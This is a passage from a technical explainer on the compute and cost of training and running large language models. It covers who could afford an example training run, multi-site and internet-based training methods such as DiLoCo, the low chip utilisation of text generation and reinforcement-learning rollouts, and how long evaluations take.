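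Epoch AI worked out the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the total at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. China has enough electricity but too few good chips. NVIDIA's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data center with the same power supply would do only 40% as much computing.

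Horinger could still do the example run easily, in a little over four days if its chips reached 40% utilisation. But Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. With that many H100s, it would last almost five months and cost $1.9 billion at October's rent. The concentration of chips therefore limits who can attempt the largest runs much more than who can train a model like the example.

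### Could a university, a start-up or a state do it?

The following steps give a rough answer for the example run:

1. Allow for lost time. If only 77% of the time goes into the finished model, as with Beam, 8.4 million chip-hours become 10.9 million.
2. Multiply by a rent that the developer can actually get. At $2.74, this comes to $30 million.
3. Add the cost of experiments. Doubling the bill to $60 million is a reasonable start for a new design, before salaries and data.
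4. Divide the chip-hours by the number of chips available in one place. With 5,000 chips, the run takes three months. With 1,250 it takes a year, about twice the practical limit of six months.
5. Check whether the team has run thousands of chips before. If not, 20% utilisation is a safer assumption than 40%, and it doubles the chip-hours.
6. Ask whether the developer needs to train a model from scratch. Adapting one with released parameters costs far less.

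A university with 500 H100s would need two and a half years to finish the run, even if nobody else used them. To finish sooner, it would have to rent chips, find a partner with a large cluster or pool chips with others over the internet. Most universities would do better to train a smaller model or adapt an existing one.

A start-up that can raise at least $60 million could do it if it can get a contract for several thousand chips without committing to them for years. If its team is as inexperienced as Reflection's was when it trained Beam, the start-up should probably budget closer to $100 million.

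For most states, access to chips and experienced engineers is a bigger obstacle than money, since $60 million is about 1% of what Horinger cost. A state that can rent chips abroad could start within months. One that is blocked by export controls, or that wants the model trained at home, would have to buy chips and build a site for them. At Horinger, the first building was running 20 months after land clearing began.

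## Training across several sites or over the internet

A developer who can't get 10,000 chips in one place can try to connect chips at several sites. Large companies do this by linking their own data centers with dedicated optical fibre. Many owners, with anything from a single gaming computer to a small data center, can also pool their chips over ordinary internet connections.

Link speed makes training across several sites a very different problem from training over the internet. Suppose each site or owner keeps a full copy of the example model and the copies exchange gradients after every update. At 32 bits per number, each copy sends 3.2 terabits and receives as much. Microsoft has a network between its AI data centers that carries up to 400 terabits per second, according to *multicluster training*, a technical note on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. At that speed, the exchange would take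 16 milliseconds, plus the signal's travel time. The exchange would take 30 hours over a typical home connection, which uploads at about 60 megabits per second according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

### One company with many sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run, which would need more power than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The design places 23 data centers near gas power plants with spare capacity and connects them with 4,800 km of fibre. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5×10^28 operations in 100 days, about 100 times as many as training Grok 4 took.

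The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues' results gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million updates, each taking just under 5 seconds. The sites exchange gradients after every update, as in ordinary data parallelism, so the distance between them doesn't affect the model's quality.

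Each exchange of gradients has to take less than 250 milliseconds to keep the run from lengthening by more than 5%. Light in the fibre covers the 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. But the fibre would cost only about $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with roughly $240 billion for the buildings and servers.

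The least certain parts of the design are chip utilisation within each site and the batch size, which have little to do with the distance between sites. Epoch AI assumes that each site can keep its chips busy, but the run is more than twice the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected utilisation to start falling on H100s. The batch is 17 times the size of the largest that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.

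The main reason to spread out a run is electricity. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities prefer several smaller customers to one large customer that might go bankrupt. But a company with many sites needs permits in many places, has more links that can fail, and can't easily adopt a future training method that needs more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites as large as they can get power for, and to spread out only the very largest runs.

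Companies have already trained across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained its first Gemini models in several data centers, with one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. In April, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google did this by making the copies of the model exchange results much less often, which also makes training over the internet possible.

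### Why ordinary training fails over the internet

If each of the example run's 1.25 million updates required a 30-hour exchange, communication alone would take about 4,200 years. Exchanging results only once every 500 updates reduces the number of exchanges to 2,500, and sending 4 bits per number instead of 32 shortens each exchange to 3.7 hours. Total communication time is then about 13 months, which is still long for a run that takes 35 days in a data center.

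Memory is a separate problem because a full copy of the example model needs at least 1.6 terabytes for training, while a high-end consumer graphics card holds 24 to 32 gigabytes. One copy would fill at least 50 such cards, and cards in different homes can't exchange partial results quickly enough to work as one machine in the usual way. Each participant must either own a large server or store only some of the model's layers.

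### Low-communication training step by step

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method for exchanging results less often, DiLoCo, in 2023. It has two kinds of update:

1. All participants start with the same parameters, and each gets a different part of the training text.
2. Each participant trains alone for a set number of updates, such as 500, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. These are the inner updates.
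3. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference shows how far, and in which direction, its copy has moved.
4. The participants exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to change the old parameters. This is the outer update, and everyone continues from the result.

For M participants, the quantity that they exchange is:

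outer gradient = (1 / M) × sum of (old parameters − participant's new parameters)

If the second optimizer only subtracted this difference from the old parameters, the result would be the average of all the copies. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the original experiments produced much better models when this optimizer used momentum, which carries part of each outer update into the next.

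All copies of the model stay identical in ordinary data parallelism, but in DiLoCo they diverge during the inner updates. The average of several good models isn't necessarily as good as one model trained on all the data, though in the original experiments quality fell only slightly with 500 inner updates.

### Compression

Participants can exchange less data by rounding the numbers to fewer bits or by sending only some of them. They usually combine this with error feedback, in which each participant records what it left out and adds it to the next exchange, so that small but persistent changes eventually reach the others.

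*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses all of these. The method divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

For the example model, this reduces an upload from 3.2 terabits to 22 gigabits, which takes six minutes at 60 megabits per second. But participants pick different positions, so everyone has to download everyone else's selection. With 20 participants, the download would take almost two hours at the same speed, and with more it would take longer.

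### Exchanging results during training

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Each copy of the model applies the merged fragment a few updates late, which makes little difference to quality if the delay is short. In Google's 2026 experiments, the copies exchanged one of 24 fragments after each update and applied the merged fragment two updates later. In simulations with eight data centers, this reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

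Participants in the 2026 version also don't have to wait for one another. A central program merges the fragments from whichever copies are ready, and gives more weight to copies that have processed more text. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With eight independent copies, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue without the failed chips. Companies may therefore want to use the method inside their own data centers too.

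Overlap hides communication completely only if the communication takes no longer than the computing. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *DiLoCoX* with a 100-billion-parameter model on three clusters joined at 1 gigabit per second. Each exchange of 32-bit values would take 1.18 hours, but 500 updates of one second each take about 0.14 hours. They conclude that such a run needs at least tenfold compression as well as overlap.

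### Splitting the model by layers

These methods still require every participant to have room for the whole model. The company Pluralis avoids that by running a pipeline over the internet, with only a few layers on each participant's machine.

For a text of 8,000 tokens, one stage of the example model would send the next about 2.3 gigabits of intermediate values, which would take 38 seconds at 60 megabits per second. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how Pluralis restricts what each layer can add to a token's representation, so that about 51 numbers can stand for the usual 5,120. The next stage can rebuild the full set exactly, because the model never learns to use anything outside that restricted range. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 38 seconds to 0.4.

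Several participants hold the same layers and must keep their copies similar. To do this, they average a small random share of their parameters, such as 5%, from time to time while training continues.

Larger models suit this method better. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them, so the links have more time to carry each number. However, a larger model may also need more stages, and each one adds another delay in processing every text.

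### The loss of quality

Epoch AI reads earlier experiments with DiLoCo as showing that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as many operations for the same result. With eight copies, the example run would take 1.8×10^25 operations, and its cost at October's rental prices would rise from $23 million to about $35 million. If every further eightfold increase in copies multiplied the required compute by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times the usual compute, but that is a long extrapolation.

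Google's newer results look better. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests with eight copies, against 70.1% with ordinary training, and did about equally well on image tests. Dense models of 2 and 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training. However, these tests may be too coarse to settle the question, because by Ho and colleagues' formula, losing a third of the compute lowers capability by only 0.07 points, about as much as better methods add in three months.

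A better way of exchanging results can also make the number of copies matter less. In *SPICE* (2026), models were better, and lost less quality as copies were added, when participants sent fewer numbers to more partners rather than more numbers to fewer partners.

The penalty depends on the number of copies, not the number of chips, so a few large partners have a big advantage over thousands of small ones. Eight universities with 1,250 H100s each could finish the example run in about 53 days, allowing for the factor of 1.5. They would do 500 updates in 20 minutes. At 4 bits per number, a connection of about 0.7 gigabits per second could exchange the results in that time, if the software could do the whole exchange while training continued.

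### Runs over the internet so far

The table lists the main pretraining runs with known amounts of data. The operation counts come from the 6-operations rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Up to 14 approved servers with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience, first run, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved participants |
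| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | At least 70 in all, up to 20 at a time |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6×10^20 | 48 single A100s |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo with 100 inner updates and 8-bit numbers. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8 minutes exchanging results.

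Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs by compute. Anyone with eight B200s could join without approval, so the organisers had to guard against useless or malicious contributions. A checking program tested whether a participant's update lowered the loss on a small sample of text. It also tested whether the update helped more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text, which an update copied from someone else wouldn't do. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

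On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, INTELLECT-1 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6% but beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of internet training, because the models learned from different data. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

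Lidin and colleagues report 94.5% "compute utilization", which is the share of time not spent on communication. Judging by their batch size and the length of each round, the chips reached about 24% of their 16-bit peak while computing. The connections were probably faster than the stated 500 megabits per second. At that speed, each participant would have needed about ten minutes to download the others' updates, but a whole exchange took 70 seconds. The run is therefore weaker evidence for training over home connections than it first appears.

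Pluralis-8B comes closer to home computers training a model together. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages and required connections of about 200 megabits per second. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the loss stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data center. The system processed 63% as many tokens as data-center H100s with the same total chip speed would have. An earlier Pluralis run used over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

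Orion-100B has as many parameters as the example model, but its developers stopped training it after two days because of the cost. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the run a test of whether the system works. The run split the model over 16 A100s, with three copies, and trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data center. At 9,000 tokens per second, the example run's 20 trillion tokens would take 70 years, even without pauses to merge the copies.

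Sixteen separate A100s rent for $20 an hour, while eight B200s cost about $50 but have 3.6 times the peak speed. The A100s therefore cost more per unit of peak speed, although Cruz also argues that the method is cheap because their hourly price is lower. At Orion's measured speed and $1.25 per chip-hour, the example run would cost about $45 million including the pauses, nearly twice as much as on rented H100s. Merging the copies less often would bring this down to about $38 million.

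The largest model by parameters came earlier, in 2025, when Qi and colleagues used DiLoCoX to show that a model with 107 billion parameters could be pretrained over links of 1 gigabit per second, 357 times as fast as with ordinary gradient exchange. 0G Labs (2026), a company involved in the work, announced in March 2026 that it had begun to retrain the model publicly. A month later, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much larger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B. If each participant still had to hold a full copy of a dense model of that size, each would need more than 80 B200s.

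### Whether internet training can catch up

Epoch AI thinks that slow connections probably won't stop internet training from reaching the frontier. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques for coping with them. Also sending 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model eight times as large and a run with about 64 times the compute. Communicating while computing could allow another factor of four. Many of these techniques haven't been tested together, but there are enough of them that not all need to work.

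Between 2020 and 2025, the largest training runs over the internet grew 600,000-fold, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs in data centers grew about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both growth rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Growth in 2026 seems to have been much slower. Twentyfold growth from the largest internet run of 2025 would have produced a run the size of the example by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used only a twenty-fifth of that compute, and the later Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B runs used even less. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew about eightfold in some 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, internet runs would grow only as fast as frontier runs.

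Finding enough chips is probably the harder problem. Covenant-72B's settings imply a total speed of about 8×10^16 useful operations per second with 20 participants. Epoch AI gives 9×10^17 for the same network, but at that speed the run would have taken six days. Templar's *checkpoint one* gives 12 September as the starting date and the finished model came out in March, so the run took months. A leading data center can do about 3×10^20 operations per second, so the gap is closer to 4,000-fold than to the 300-fold that Epoch AI reports.

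Two earlier projects suggest how far such networks might grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 operations per second. At that rate, the example run would take about two months if all the computing went into useful training. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of 3×10^27 operations. From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that internet networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

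Bitcoin grew so large because it pays its participants, and it is less clear how an AI network could do the same. If everyone who helps to train a model can copy it, nobody has to pay the network to use it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each participant only some of the layers and selling access to the whole model. To stop someone from collecting the layers one by one, neighbouring stages regularly multiply their parameters by a random matrix and its inverse. The two cancel out when the stages work together, but layers copied at different times no longer fit together.

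In tests on models with about a billion parameters or fewer, repairing such a mismatched model took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train it from scratch, and the protection added only 1.6% to training time. The method might protect the network's income, but people would still have to be willing to pay for the model, and companies with large data centers can offer better ones.

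## Estimating text generation and reinforcement learning

The usual assumption of 40% utilisation applies to pretraining. When a model writes text token by token, to answer a user or to attempt a task in reinforcement learning (RL), the chips spend most of their time moving data. An estimate based on 40% utilisation can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

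A model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, called prefill, however long the prompt is. It then generates the answer in a stage called decoding, which takes one forward pass per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the steps that must happen in sequence this way. If the example model reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writes an answer of the same length, prefill requires 100 layer computations in sequence and decoding requires about 800,000.

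Processing the prompt and generating the answer each take about 1.6×10^15 operations. Eight H100s at 40% of their 8-bit peak can process the prompt in a quarter of a second, but they need at least 30 seconds to generate the answer.

Memory bandwidth explains the difference. At 8 bits per parameter, the example model takes up 100 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it for every token they generate. Eight H100s together read 26.8×10^12 bytes per second, so one pass takes 3.7 milliseconds and a single user gets at most about 270 tokens a second. The arithmetic would take only 13 microseconds at peak speed, so the chips run at 0.3% of their peak, as in the earlier single-token example. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) reports a test in which decoding hardly slowed down with only half of a chip's calculating units.

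The most effective remedy is batching, in which the chips read the parameters once and use them for many requests. Each request supplies one token per pass, so H100s need about 300 requests to reach the balance between arithmetic and memory described earlier. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that for short texts, a batch larger than this would slow every user down without lowering the cost. With 300 requests, eight H100s could in theory generate 80,000 tokens a second, or 270 for each user. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per chip-hour, the cost of a million tokens would fall from $23 to 8 cents.

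### Why real batches fall short

Attention needs stored values from every earlier token in a conversation, and each request has its own. Suppose each layer of the example model stores 2,048 numbers per token, a common amount, at one byte each. A context of 8,000 tokens then takes up 1.6 gigabytes, and 300 such contexts take up 490 gigabytes. These contexts and the parameters just fit into the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s, but the chips must read all of the contexts to add one token to each. Each pass now takes 22 milliseconds, so each user gets 45 tokens a second and the chips generate 13,600 tokens a second in total, or 17% of peak.

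A bigger batch can't fix this, because each added request has its own context to read. At 8,000 tokens per request, utilisation could never exceed 21%, even with unlimited memory. At 32,000 tokens, only 82 requests fit in memory and utilisation is about 4%. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a similar case with 64 requests on an H20, an NVIDIA chip with high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. Even when the software uses 80% of that bandwidth, the chip reaches only 12% of its peak arithmetic speed. An H100 doing the same work would reach about 1.5% of its peak.

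Delay between chips also limits generation speed. Erdil assumes four exchanges of partial results per layer, each with about 9 microseconds of network delay inside an 8-chip server and 4 microseconds to start the calculation. For 100 layers, this adds 5.2 milliseconds per token. With this delay and a realistic 75% of peak memory bandwidth, a single user of the example model gets about 98 tokens a second instead of 270.

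Adding more chips barely helps, because reading from memory takes less time but exchanging data between chips takes more. By the same formulas, the user would get 103 tokens a second with 16 chips and only 96 with 32.

Software can add further delays. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth when generating text for one user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the much slower L4 used 81% of its own. The H100 finished each small piece of work so fast that it kept waiting for the main processor to start the next one.

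Answers also differ in length. Serving programs produce one token for every active request at each step, and they replace finished requests with new ones as long as there is a queue. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) points out that limits on the delay per token restrict batching when companies serve people. An RL run has no reader waiting for each token, so it can use larger batches, but its queue runs out at the end of each round.

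### Other remedies and their limits

**Separate chips for reading and writing.** Reading the prompt (prefill) keeps the calculating units busy and writing the output (decoding) keeps the memory busy, so many operators run them on separate chips. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a system of 96 H100s read 52,300 tokens and wrote 22,300 tokens a second per 8-chip server. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, those rates use about 24% of the chips' peak 8-bit computing speed for reading and 10% for writing. *RAPID-Serve* notes that the reading chips must send the stored context to the writing chips, and that much of the reading chips' memory is empty afterwards.

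**Speculative decoding.** A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a prompt. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely both models thought it was, and it replaces the first one it rejects. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If each drafted token has a probability a of being accepted and the small model drafts g tokens, then:

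average tokens per pass = (1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, one pass of the large model yields about three tokens. Erdil calculates that speculative decoding raises the top speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and increases the cost per token by 12%.

Speculative decoding relies on calculating units that would otherwise be idle. With 75 requests and four drafted tokens for each, an H100 server already has 300 tokens to process per pass, which is enough to keep those units busy. Checking more drafted tokens than that takes extra time, and the work spent on rejected ones is wasted.

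Mixture-of-experts models read few of their parameters for a single token, but different tokens need different experts. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts at random, one token uses 3% of them and a batch of 100 uses 96%. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a large batch can make the chips load nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. Balancing reading and arithmetic on H100s would then take over 5,000 requests, compared with 300 for a dense model.

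Lower-precision numbers take up less memory, so chips have less data to read and more room for context. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, four B300s running Beam at 4 bits generated six times as many tokens per chip as eight running it at 16 bits, when every user got 50 tokens a second. At 8 bits, the gain was 1.6-fold. The 4-bit version kept about 99% of the original's median test score.

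**Chips with more memory and bandwidth**

The next table comes from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. R1 is a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3. The token counts include the prompts, which had about eight tokens for every token generated.

| Chip | Tokens per second per chip, with 50 per user | Highest total measured |
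|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | 1,376 |
| H200 | 982 | 2,965 |
| B300 | 1,779 | 15,868 |

The H200 has the same calculating units as the H100 but more and faster memory. At 50 tokens a second per user, it handled 13 times as many tokens as the H100. R1's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, slightly more than eight H100s can hold, so the H100s probably had to send data between servers over slower links.

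Operators still have to choose between speed for each user and total output. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* reports that eight Blackwell chips can generate over 250 tokens a second for one user, or over 30,000 a second in total. DeepSeek chose large batches for its own service. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 168 billion output tokens in one day at 20 to 22 tokens a second per user, so the system was writing about 90,000 answers at once.

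### What happens in an RL step

Each round of RL combines slow generation with ordinary training. The model first generates several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task, such as 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks. After the rollouts are scored, the trainer changes the parameters to make those with above-average scores for their task more likely and the others less likely. The chips can process all the tokens in parallel during this training step because the text already exists.

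In synchronous RL, each round starts only after the previous round's update, and the updated model generates all of its rollouts. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generation took 49% of each step for a 32-billion-parameter model, or 58% when the model reasoned at length. *RollPacker* (2025) reports about 70% in tests on 32 H800s, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports nearly the same share.

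### Waiting for the longest rollout

Much of that time goes to a few long answers. *RollPacker* reports tests in which three quarters of the answers had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had up to 16,000. At 270 tokens a second, a 1,100-token answer takes about 4 seconds and a 16,000-token answer takes about a minute. The trainer needs the whole batch, so most chips sit idle until the last answer is finished.

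*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that for 46% to 82% of the generation time, only one rollout was still running. In one test with 128 rollouts, each chip's speed fell from 13.7×10^12 operations per second at the start to 0.11×10^12 near the end.

Adding chips lets a system generate more rollouts at once but does little to shorten the time the longest one takes. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system, finds that more GPUs speed up the training part of a step but only marginally reduce the wait for long rollouts. Speculative decoding is better suited to this phase, and *Seer* (2025) recommends it, because few requests are still running and the calculating units are mostly idle.

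Developers could also cut slow rollouts short, but this changes what the model learns. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that time limits can favour short answers. Developers who discard long rollouts also lose training data that, according to *DORA* (2026), is especially valuable for learning.

### Asynchronous RL

In asynchronous RL, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train the model. The trainer uses whatever rollouts are ready, so a slow one doesn't hold up the rest. But the model then learns partly from text generated by its older versions. *KnitTrans* (2026) defines a token's staleness as the number of versions by which the model that generated it trails the one being trained. If version 12 generated a token and the trainer uses it to update version 17, the token's staleness is 5.

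Too much staleness can make training worse, because the trainer learns from text generated by an older version of the model, which may behave differently from the current one. Many developers still prefer synchronous RL for its stability, according to *Seer*. The evidence so far suggests that a delay of a few versions does little harm. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) compared synchronous training with delays of up to four steps and found that scores rose equally fast, but the test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and a 2,048-token context.

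In Beam, a much larger case, staleness averaged five versions. The probabilities of the generating and training models differed about 2.5 times as much as they did just after a restart, when all rollouts are fresh. Training remained stable and test scores rose throughout the run, but Reflection had no synchronous run of that size to compare it with.

Asynchronous RL also leaves some of the chips that generate text idle part of the time. *TAILROLL* (2026) examines a system in which each request stays on the chips that first received it, so some groups of chips build up queues while others are underused.

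### INTELLECT-2

Generation needs no exchange of gradients and much less memory than training, so it is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining is. Prime Intellect used this for INTELLECT-2, in which a trusted cluster trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from volunteers' machines. Epoch AI counts more than 800 of these machines. One round of the shorter of its two main experiments went as follows:

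1. The trainers sent 62 gigabytes of new parameters to relay servers, which passed them on to the volunteers in 14 minutes on average.
2. The volunteers generated rollouts, and the first file arrived about 10 minutes later. A fixed rule chose the tasks so that nobody could pick easy ones.
3. Trusted validators checked the files, usually within a minute.
4. About 22 minutes after the broadcast, the trainers had enough rollouts for the next round. Training also took them about 22 minutes per round, so they hardly had to wait.

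Each volunteer submits a compact record of the model's internal values, and a validator recomputes those values by running the finished text through the model. The check works because the validator can process the text in parallel, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it. Validators also look for rollouts cut short to save work.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that the volunteers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainers. This is surprising, because training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it. The ratio is high partly because the system discarded every group of rollouts with identical scores, which can't be used to tell which attempts were better. But filtering alone would have to discard more than 90% of the tokens to produce that ratio, so the figure may reflect the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed.

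INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, only slightly above the 76.6% scored by the model it started from, which had already been through a lot of RL. It is therefore better evidence that volunteers can supply the rollouts than that they can produce a leading model. For its successor, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect kept training and generation on separate chips but ran both centrally.

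### RL on 10,500 chips

Reflection's RL run for Beam used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. That is up to 7 million chip-hours, more than twice what pretraining took. The wider RL effort, including trial runs and the final merging of two models, produced over 100 million rollouts.

Generation used most of the cluster, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text for every chip used for training. The median rollout lasted 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. About one in five training steps included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. Many tasks required the model to use software tools, so these times include waiting for programs to run.

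Reflection sent out new parameters after every update without stopping the rollouts in progress, so different versions of the model could write parts of the same rollout. It also set a time limit for each kind of task and discarded rollouts that exceeded it, which risks favouring short answers.

Processing input remained a large part of the work. In a task with many turns, each turn sends the model the whole conversation again. The software could reuse over 94% of this input from memory, but for much of the run the remaining input still contained more tokens than the model generated.

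### A worked RL stage

Suppose the example model generates 1 trillion tokens in RL and trains on every one of them. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generation takes 2×10^23 operations. Training takes 6 per parameter per token, or 6×10^23 in total. If H100s reach 5% of their 16-bit peak in generation and 40% in training, the stage takes:

- **Generation:** 2×10^23 / (0.05 × 989×10^12) = 4.0×10^9 chip-seconds, or 1.12 million chip-hours.
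- **Training:** 6×10^23 / (0.4 × 989×10^12) = 1.5×10^9 chip-seconds, or 0.42 million chip-hours.

Generation accounts for a quarter of the stage's operations but 73% of its 1.5 million chip-hours. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the stage costs about $4.2 million. It adds 7% to pretraining's operations, the measure used in legal thresholds, and 18% to its chip-hours.

The 5% is an assumption that two measurements can replace. LMSYS's system generated text at 10% of its chips' 8-bit peak, which equals 21% of their 16-bit peak. For Beam, the numbers of training and generating chips give an indirect figure. If the training chips had reached 40% utilization, the generating chips would have reached only 2.5% to 3.4%.

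| Basis for generation | Share of 16-bit peak | Total chip-hours | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, serving users | 21% | 0.7 million | 39% |
| Assumption | 5% | 1.5 million | 73% |
| Beam, 3.9 chips per training chip | 3.4% | 2.1 million | 80% |
| Beam, 5.4 chips per training chip | 2.5% | 2.7 million | 84% |

The LMSYS figure comes from a well-tuned system with prompts of 2,000 tokens, so it is too optimistic for long RL tasks. Beam's ratio comes from a real RL run and includes reading, discarded rollouts and waiting for tools. For long tasks with tools, about 3%, or 2 to 3 million chip-hours, is therefore the better estimate. For short mathematics problems, 5% or more is plausible.

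Chip-hours are also a poor guide to how soon a synchronous run could finish. If the average rollout has 10,000 tokens, the stage needs 100 million rollouts, or about 24,400 rounds of 4,096. If the longest rollout in each round has 30,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second per rollout, generation alone takes 85 days. On 10,000 chips, the 1.5 million chip-hours would take just over six days, but a synchronous run couldn't keep those chips busy because each 8-chip server would have only three or four rollouts to work on at a time. To keep them busy, the developer would have to use much larger rounds or train asynchronously.

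## Planning evaluations and their running time

The model stays fixed during an evaluation, so testers with enough chips can run all the attempts at once. The evaluation then takes as long as the slowest attempt, plus the time people need before and after.

### From fixed answers to studies with people

The quickest tests are multiple-choice, because the model doesn't have to write anything. It reads each question with each possible answer, and software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. If the example model reads 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each, it performs 10^18 operations. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation can do that in about five minutes, for about $2 in rent.

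Other tests require short written answers, often several per question. Ten answers of 1,000 tokens to each of 10,000 questions make 100 million tokens. At 13,600 tokens a second, the rate calculated earlier for eight H100s with long contexts, generating them takes two hours and costs about $45. A hundred such servers would take just over a minute. Adding more servers could not cut the time below about ten seconds, because the example model writes only about 100 tokens a second for a single user.

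Tests of agents take much longer. The model works in an environment, usually an isolated computer with files and programs. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the results. The model must receive each result before it can choose the next command, so one attempt can last hours.

Studies with people depend least on chips. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI agents can do, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It drew partly on interviews and informal polls of staff, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a newer model can easily appear before a study of that length ends. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October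 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

### A worked example

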